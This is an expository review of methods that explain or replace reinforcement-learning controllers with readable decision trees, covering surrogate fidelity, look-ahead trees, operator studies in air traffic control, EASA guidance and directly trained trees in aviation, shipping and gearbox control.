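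In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) ran an improved tree alongside the docking network and designed different displays for developers and seafarers. The tree has 312 leaves, each with a formula for each of the ship's five controls. On average, its outputs differed from the network's by at most about 2 percent of each control's range. Developers get detailed plots in which shading marks the gap between tree and network. They can study these plots at length, whereas a seafarer has to decide quickly whether to intervene and has other instruments to watch.

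The seafarers' display therefore draws the thruster forces on a picture of the ship and reduces the inputs to four: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. Each gets a bar for its influence on the current action. The calculation starts from an input's share of the leaf's formula,

$$I_f = \frac{w_f x_f}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

where $x_f$ is the input's value and $w_f$ its weight. The display then adds up the sizes of these shares over all five controls and ignores their signs. If the ship's speed raises one thruster's force with a share of 0.3 and lowers another's with the same share, the bar shows 0.6, as it would if both forces rose. A seafarer can see that speed mattered but not what it did.

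The display also omits the questions on the path to the leaf and has no counterpart to the developers' shading. Leaving out the shading seems like a mistake, because the seafarer is the one who might act on a bad explanation, and a single warning light would take little attention. Gjærum and colleagues did not test either display with its intended users.

### Looking ahead from the current state

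To give an earlier warning, software can copy the current state into a simulator, let the network control the copy for a few steps, and show what the network does. For the speed-advisory networks, three steps would cover 36 seconds. The forecast runs the network itself rather than a surrogate, so it has no fidelity problem, but the simulator may get the wind or another aircraft's next turn wrong.

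A single run shows only one possible future. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, combine many runs into a tree. Its nodes are the network's actions, not questions about the state, and its branches are different ways the situation may develop:

1. Make many copies of the current state, and put the network's action for that state at the root.
2. Advance every copy by one step in the simulator. Chance events make the copies differ.
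3. Compute the network's next action in each copy, and start with one branch for the most common action. Assign all the copies to it and add up how much value they would lose by taking that action instead of the network's.
4. If the total loss is above a set limit, add a branch for the next most common action and reassign the copies. Stop when the loss is small enough or the tree has reached its maximum number of branches.
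5. Repeat from step 2 for every branch that still has enough copies, down to a chosen depth.

Each node also shows the probability of reaching it and examples of the states that lead there. Suppose that, out of 1,000 copies, the network would decelerate in 700, hold in 280 and accelerate in 20. With at most two branches, the 20 accelerations have to be grouped with one of the other actions, so the reader never sees them. Even without that limit, they could disappear if accelerating were worth only slightly more than holding. VIPER has the same weakness. For operators, engineers should measure the loss by how often the action is wrong, and keep any rare action that would be dangerous to miss.

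Mern and colleagues tested the trees by restricting the network to the actions on their branches. In a simulated pandemic, where the network chose which city should start vaccinating next, this restriction lowered the average score by 1.6 percent. A LIME model scored 23.0 percent lower than the unrestricted network, but it chose actions by itself, while the restricted network still chose among the tree's branches. In a simple grid game, the restriction lowered the score by 4.4 percent when one move in ten went astray and did not lower it when every move succeeded. Mern and colleagues conclude that the method suits tasks with little randomness.

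These results measure return, not how often the network's next action appeared in the tree. Mern and colleagues guarantee that the actions will follow one of the tree's paths, but only if the tree restricts the network. An unrestricted network could take an action that the tree has merged into another.

Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, use a look-ahead tree to advise an operator whether to accept a network's recommendation. Their network sets the traffic lights at one simulated junction, choosing among four signal phases every five seconds. The method, SPOT, works as follows:

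1. Draw 100 actions at random according to the network's probabilities, and count how often each comes up.
2. Simulate each action that came up, and repeat the draw in the resulting state, to a depth of three steps.
3. Trace the most frequent path, and the most likely path that starts with the second most frequent action.
4. Compare the queues, rewards and estimated future returns along the two paths, and add up the evidence for each.
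5. Show one of three labels, TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE, with a short text giving the main reasons.

In the demonstration, a stopped vehicle blocks a lane beyond the range of the junction's sensors. Two decisions later, SPOT shows INTERVENE, although the network strongly favours the action it chose. Fifty decisions after that, with the lane still blocked, it shows TRUST. Gozlan and Goldman present this as evidence that looking ahead reveals trouble that the current sensor readings don't show. But they don't compare either decision with a run without the blockage, so something else may have caused the INTERVENE label. Every simulated state in the tree also relies on the same limited sensors.

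SPOT's sampling is unnecessary if the aim is only to predict the network's action. In operation, the network always takes its most probable action, which software can compute directly. If two actions have probabilities of 52 and 48 percent, the less probable one will be drawn more often in about a third of 100-draw samples. The counts of each action are more useful for showing how close the decision was. Gozlan and Goldman plan user studies but have not yet run any, and Mern and colleagues report no tests with people either.

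Simulating future states could also make a memorised tree safer. Software could apply the tree to each simulated state and warn the operator only when the network is about to act differently from the tree, for example "in 24 seconds: accelerate, not hold". These warnings would take far less attention than a full forecast, though none of these papers tries them. The simulator would also need to include the operator's own plans, because an air traffic controller who clears another aircraft through the gap changes what the network will do.

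### Putting the tree into words

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to turn a tree's path into ordinary sentences. Their 29 participants, all university students, watched a medic and an engineer search a grid of rooms for victims. The participants predicted the next move significantly better with the language model's text than with a template that listed the conditions on the same path. The model had added a likely purpose, such as exploring every room before clearing rubble.

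The tree doesn't contain that purpose, so the language model has to infer it, and it can also invent facts. Participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some accepted explanations they knew did not fit the agent's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of a different agent.

Zhang and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 on moves that an agent might make either to explore or to rescue someone. Without the tree's path, GPT-4 interpreted the moves as rescues and misidentified the strategy of exploring agents in all 20 cases. With the path, it was right in 18. This is good evidence for including the path, but it also suggests that where a tree is wrong, the language model might well write a convincing reason for an action that the network isn't going to take. The agents in this test followed hand-written rules, which a tree can probably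 copy more easily than a network's behaviour.

A path also gives only the conditions for the current move and omits the tree's other branches, which may contain the next action. When an agent with the rescue strategy was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted the following move correctly in only 8 of 20 cases with the path, compared with 13 without it.

For a tree with eight leaves, engineers could have a language model draft an explanation of each leaf, correct the drafts by hand and print them next to the diagram. This would prevent the model from generating false explanations during operation. The diagram should stay, since people predicted a simulated car's behavior better from a drawn tree than from text.

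### What air traffic controllers thought of explanations

Two experiments tested explanations with air traffic controllers. Both are relevant to what a display should show, although neither used a surrogate tree or asked participants to predict a network's behavior.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, recruited 21 people. The abstract counts 10 experts and 11 students, while the method section has 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting, altering and combining them. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a proposed solution for up to a minute and then drew their own. They saw the solutions in three forms:

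- only the new routes and the instructions to give
- the same with a heat map of safe and conflicting routes
- a storyboard with the steps in order, an alternative, and the latest moment to act

Participants found the plain solution significantly more acceptable than either explanation. On difficult conflicts, their average rating for understanding why the algorithm had proposed a solution was 3.44 out of 5 for every form. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain version, mainly because it was quicker to use. Participants warned that the heat map could hide information on the radar screen and that the storyboard could take up too much attention. Students were more open to the heat map, and many participants wanted explanations only on request.

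Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of urgent decisions and using them in training and in reviews afterwards. This fits Kravaris and colleagues' study, in which the Spanish operators consulted explanations mostly while learning the system. But the recommendation about training is based only on opinions, because the experiment didn't train anyone with the explanations. Two participants warned that students who saw the AI's solutions too early might copy them before developing their own strategies.

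In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, and excluded two because of faulty data. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they responded to advice that matched their own habits, advice that matched the group's habits, and advice that matched neither because it came from software that optimised the route. Each kind of advice was shown with three levels of explanation: a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of conflicting headings, or both with a text that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

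The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect. The type of advice affected agreement and acceptance, but not consistently. In one scenario, the Italian controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, while in another the Swedish controllers agreed least with it. The distance the advice aimed for seems to explain much of this. Controllers who preferred a similar distance generally responded better to the optimised advice, while the others tended to respond worse as the explanation became more detailed.

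Westin and colleagues suggest that the details made it easier to notice a disagreement. If so, the explanation worked, even though it reduced acceptance. A tree should be judged the same way. Marking its weak spots may well lower operators' trust in it, which is an improvement if they were trusting it too much.

In both experiments, participants could already see the advice when they responded. The results therefore give good reason to keep detailed explanations off a busy screen, but they don't show whether learning a tree beforehand would help someone anticipate the advice.

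### What European guidance asks for

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, released in early March 2024 (AIN, 2024), sets objectives for the clarity, relevance, timing and validity of explanations. Its treatment of time-critical situations implies that operators should use the tree mainly in training. Fidelity figures for each situation and a live check for mismatches between the tree and the network would be sensible evidence of validity.

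EASA's proposed third issue was open for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise from a distance or be absent. Remote drone operators have fewer direct cues about what the aircraft is doing, so a description that helps them anticipate what it will do may be more useful to them than to a pilot in the cockpit.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. It published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that explainability is one of their main elements. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation law.

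### After the network is retrained

A tree describes one version of a network. If retraining changes the network's action in only 3 percent of the 10,000 test states, the old tree's overall fidelity could move from 96 percent to anywhere between 93 and 99 percent. If all 300 changes fall in close encounters, its fidelity in those encounters could drop from 58 percent to zero. The old tree may then be dangerous to rely on, even if the new network is better at keeping aircraft apart.

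Engineers therefore have to rebuild the description and test it again:

1. Run the old and new networks on the same states, and train a disagreement tree on the differences. The result can tell operators what has changed.
2. Fit a new tree to the new network. If several trees are about equally faithful, choose the one most like the old tree, so that operators have less to relearn.
3. Measure fidelity again in every situation, and repeat the search for disagreements. An old exception may now be wrong, and a leaf that was reliable may need a blank.
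4. Check any written explanations against the new leaves.
5. Repeat the forward-prediction test, including with operators who learned the old tree and may still remember it.

A developer who updates a network every month would have to retrain pilots every month too, or let them fly with an outdated description of it. It may be better to combine small improvements into one larger update. The display software should also check that the tree and the network belong to the same version, and show no explanation if they don't.

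## Using the tree as the controller instead

The checking and retraining are necessary only because the tree and the network are separate. A readable tree that controls the aircraft itself has no disagreement region, but it can still have errors. A wrong leaf, which in a surrogate would mislead the pilot, now makes the aircraft do the wrong thing. Replacing the network therefore makes sense only if a tree small enough to read can control the aircraft well.

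### Rudin's argument and the reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using an opaque model with a separate explanation when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which, people can't trust the explanation, so they can't trust the model either. Engineers also have to debug two models instead of one.

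The argument about trust is weaker when engineers know where the surrogate's errors occur. A surrogate with 98 percent fidelity in routine flight is useful for describing routine flight, even if it is poor in close encounters. But Rudin's main recommendation doesn't depend on this point, because if a readable model performs as well as the network, there is little reason to accept a description with any errors.

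Rudin calls it a myth that readable models necessarily perform worse. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable one exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform.

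The usual objection is that a readable model may perform worse, or may have to grow too large to read. This objection is stronger for controllers than for Rudin's examples, which are mostly one-off predictions about people or equipment, because a controller's small errors can compound. Rudin concedes that good readable models can take a lot of computing and expertise to build.

Ringer and Tokic found that trees with up to 1,024 leaves came close to the networks they were distilled from on most of ten simulated tasks. On one version of lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. But a running robot scored 5,023 with a tree and 8,898 with its network, and a walking robot scored 1,815 with a tree and 3,917 with its network. Ringer and Tokic suspect that these trees needed more leaves, although 1,024 is already far too many for a person to read.

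### Training a tree directly

Engineers can train the tree on the task itself instead of having it copy a network. This is difficult with gradient descent, the usual training method for networks, because it improves a model through many tiny adjustments. A tiny change to a threshold in an ordinary tree usually changes no action, so gradient descent gives no indication of which way to move the threshold.

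One solution is to train a soft tree, whose output changes smoothly, and harden it into an ordinary tree afterwards. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, did this in the same project in which people found a network harder to interpret than a tree. They harden each node in two steps and then simplify the leaves:

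1. Keep only the input with the largest weight.
2. Divide the node's threshold by that weight, so that the input can be compared with it directly.
3. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

Suppose a soft node gives more weight to "yes" than "no" when $0.6x + 0.5y > 0.55$. Hardening keeps only $x$ and changes the test to $x > 0.55/0.6 \approx 0.917$. At $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.9$, the weighted sum is 0.75, so the soft node gives more weight to "yes", but the hardened node gives "no". If both inputs range from 0 to 1 and all combinations are equally likely, hardening changes the preferred answer in 42 percent of states.

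The actual losses varied greatly between tasks. These are average rewards, where higher is better:

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Network | Ordinary tree fitted to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

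Hardening barely reduced performance on the pole task but severely reduced it on the lunar lander task. The hardened trees still outperformed ordinary trees fitted to the actions of the best model for each task, although the ordinary trees had no DAgger rounds to correct their mistakes.

In the wildfire task, two simulated drones follow two spreading fires, and the hardened tree did much better than the network. The network may have trained badly, since Silva and colleagues found that networks succeeded with only a narrow range of designs. The more useful result is that a drone operator could see from the tree that it would be unsuitable for a fire spreading southeast. The tree never sends a drone south or east, because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest.

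*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that avoids hardening. Throughout training, the tree chooses actions by asking ordinary one-input questions, and SYMPOL uses a smooth approximation only to calculate adjustments to the tree. The finished trees have about 50 nodes on average and perform about as well as networks in most of the test tasks. Training is less stable than for a network, because a change to the first question can send many states down a different path.

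The strongest recent results come from trees that use weighted sums. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, found a way to write such a tree as a network, train it by gradient descent and read the tree back without hardening. Their trees matched or beat networks on all six control tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Depth of tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
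|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 4 | 500 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 6 | 4 | −82.5 | −84 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 5 | 252.5 | 245 |
| StarCraft II battle | 32 | 6 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Lunar lander, continuous thrust | 8 | 4 | 282.5 | 276.1 |
| Two-legged walker | 24 | 7 | 325.4 | 315.3 |

On the first lunar lander task, the tree had 32 leaves, while VIPER needed more than 1,300 for comparable performance. Panda and colleagues gave each network about as many adjustable numbers as the tree, so a larger network might have done better. The trees are also harder to read than their depth suggests. Each question in the walker's tree combines 24 weighted inputs, so reaching a leaf takes 168 multiplications, and each leaf has its own formulas for the motors. These results show that a tree with few leaves can control such machines, but not that a person could predict what it will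 do. SYMPOL's trees are more promising for that because each question uses only one input.

### Searching for the best small tree

A computer can also try small trees one after another and keep the best. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents a search that does this without a network to imitate. Engineers supply a simulator, a goal such as reaching the top of a hill, some starting states, a size limit and a list of permitted thresholds. The program runs each candidate tree in the simulator, starting with the smallest.

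The number of candidates is the main obstacle. With $P$ permitted questions and $A$ actions, the number of trees of one shape with $n$ questions is

$$P^n \times A^{n+1}$$

With 40 permitted questions and two actions, there are about a million possible trees of a given shape with three questions. For an aircraft controller with thirty inputs, ten thresholds per input and three actions, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ possible trees of a given shape with seven questions.

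The search uses results from earlier runs to skip many candidates. Suppose a tree contains the question "Is the gap at least 1 mile?", and the smallest gap that got a "yes" during the run was 2.3 miles. Changing the threshold to 2 miles would give the same answers and therefore the same run, so the program goes straight to 3 miles. The program also stops a run as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best tree so far.

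For trees of depth two on the pole task, skipping reduced the number of trees the program had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000, and the time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2. Some trees of depth three balanced the pole for the full 10,000 steps. But the search slows down quickly as the number of choices increases. For the valley car, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per input lengthened the search from 6 seconds to more than 7 minutes.

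The result is the best tree within the size limit for the permitted thresholds and the chosen starting states. The guarantee doesn't cover other starting states or random events such as gusts of wind. Demirović and colleagues don't compare their trees with networks, so the performance lost by keeping the tree small is unknown. Still, if a completed search finds no adequate tree, engineers learn that they need more questions, better inputs or an opaque controller.

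*dtControl2+$\varepsilon$* (2026) reports similar limits for other exact methods, one of which doesn't scale beyond depth three. Its own method accepts a controller that is worse than the best by a limited amount, $\varepsilon$, if that allows a smaller tree. This is often a sensible trade for operators, provided the loss in performance doesn't occur in emergencies.

### Converting a network exactly

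Some networks can be turned into trees that choose exactly the same actions. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for networks made of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative numbers. The tree first tests whether each ReLU is on or off. Each action's score is then a weighted sum of the inputs, and the remaining tests find the highest score. The method leaves out any test whose result is already determined by earlier ones.

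Take the tiny network from the discussion of formal checks, which scores "decelerate" at 1 and "hold" at $\max(0, g-4)$, where $g$ is the gap in miles. The exact tree is:

```
Is the gap more than 4 miles?
├─ no  → DECELERATE
└─ yes → Is the gap more than 5 miles?
         ├─ no  → DECELERATE
         └─ yes → HOLD
```

A person would write "hold if the gap is more than 5 miles". The conversion adds the extra question because it follows the network's internal calculation, including steps that don't affect the action. A network with many ReLUs can have a huge number of such steps, and each question may involve a weighted sum of all the inputs.

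Chang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the tree's size that grows much more slowly with the network's width than in earlier conversions, but still very fast with the number of inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, doubling that layer's width multiplies the limit by 4 with two inputs and by about a billion with thirty. Real trees may be far smaller than the limit, but Chang and colleagues used only two and four inputs in their experiments.

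The converted tree has 100 percent fidelity, so it performs exactly as well as the network. The paper calls it a soft tree, although each state follows a single path to one leaf. The tree is meant for software, not people, and an operator would gain nothing from it because it is too long to use. Proving properties was up to 21 times faster for the tree than for the network in the valley car task, and up to twice as fast in the pole task. The paper suggests leaving the network in control and using the tree only for proofs.

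### From a network to a gearbox table

Engineers working on automatic gearboxes replaced the network because they did not think they could put one in a car. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues explain in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (2025) that the car industry's software safety standard does not cover machine learning. Control engineers therefore use look-up tables, which they can inspect and test entry by entry.

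They first tried to learn a table directly. The program had to learn every entry separately, which took too many trials, and they had to choose the thresholds by hand beforehand. So they trained networks to choose a gear based on the car's speed, the engine's speed and the accelerator pedal's position. The reward penalised fuel use and any departure from a set speed profile. They then recorded a network's choices in a million evenly spaced states and fitted a tree of depth three to those choices.

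To make the table, they collected every threshold in the tree. If input $i$ has $N_i$ thresholds, the table has

$$S = \prod_i (N_i + 1)$$

entries. The tree had two thresholds for car speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives $3 \times 5 \times 2 = 30$. This is the half of the table for a pedal pressed no more than halfway:

| Engine speed (rpm) | Car up to 20.45 km/h | 20.45 to 39.54 km/h | Above 39.54 km/h |
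|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | gear 2 | gear 6 | gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,485 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| 3,485 to 3,545 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| 3,545 to 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| Above 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 5 |

The last entry looks wrong, since a fast-moving car whose engine is already turning fast has little need for a lower gear. In simulation, the table shifted down to gear 5 at one point where the network stayed in gear 8. Laflamme and colleagues point out that an engineer could change the entry to 8 and test the table again. Two of the engine-speed thresholds would then be redundant, so the table could shrink from 30 entries to 18. If the tree had been a surrogate, this entry would have misdescribed the network, and changing the network's behaviour would have been much harder.

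However, the simplified table kept only 27 percent of the network's improvement in fuel economy over the existing controller. On the driving cycle used for training, the network achieved 46.5 miles per gallon, the table 40.9 and the existing controller 38.8. The table followed the set speed better, with no faults, compared with eight for each of the others. Trees needed a depth of about nine to match their networks reliably.

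This example was also favourable because it was chosen as the smallest tree that beat the existing controller. On other driving cycles, trees of depth three generally did worse than the networks and varied more. Even a readable table can surprise people. This one changes gear much more often than the existing controller because the reward ignored comfort and wear. No single entry shows the frequent gear changes, which became clear only when the table was run.

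### Deciding between a tree, a surrogate and no description

The gearbox engineers had to compare their tree with the existing controller, because they had ruled out the network. Where regulators would accept either, engineers can decide as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, set the largest acceptable loss of performance for each kind of situation. Use forward-prediction tests to find out how large a tree operators can handle.
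2. Build the best network and the best readable trees, whether by direct training, search or distillation. Run them all in the same simulated situations.
3. If a readable tree stays within the limits in every situation that matters, deploy the tree.
4. If none does and the network is safe enough, keep the network and fit a surrogate for fidelity. Give operators the surrogate if it predicts the network better than they can unaided in the situations that matter.
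5. If it doesn't, give no description of the whole policy. A surrogate may still cover routine flight, with the other situations marked as blank. For those, operators can have short forecasts, a few tested exceptions or statements that engineers have proved about the network.

Here are three made-up cases, with losses of separation per 10,000 close encounters and a limit of 0.5 extra losses:

| Losses with network | Losses with tree in control | Surrogate's fidelity in close encounters | Operators' unaided accuracy | Decision |
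|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.1 | not needed | not needed | Deploy the tree |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 85% | 70% | Keep the network, with a surrogate |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 58% | 70% | Keep the network, with no global description |

Average reward is not enough for step 3. Ringer and Tokic count their walking robot as successful at an average of 1,500 points. Their tree averaged 1,815, but with a standard deviation of 1,061, so many runs probably fell short. For rare failures, engineers also need a great many simulations. If two controllers both lose separation in 2 of 10,000 encounters, an 80 percent chance of showing that the tree is within the limit of 0.5 takes about

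$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.0002}{0.00005^2} \approx 990{,}000$$

simulated encounters with each controller, at a one-sided significance level of 5 percent.

The limit itself is harder to choose. In the second case, the network looks twice as safe as the tree, but the simulation may not include operators who act on wrong predictions. If their mistakes added more than 2 losses of separation per 10,000 encounters with the network, and fewer with the tree, the tree could be the safer choice. This is a good reason to allow some loss of performance, and to include people in the comparison before rejecting the tree.

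Engineers could also use a tree to control routine flight and a network to control close encounters. In the 10,000-state example, an operator who followed the tree in routine flight would then predict correctly in all 9,500 routine states. Including the operator's unaided predictions in close encounters, the total would be 9,850 correct, compared with 9,660 for a surrogate that leaves close encounters blank. The display would have to show which controller was active. Engineers would also have to test the handover, because the tree's choices could lead to close encounters that the network was never trained on.
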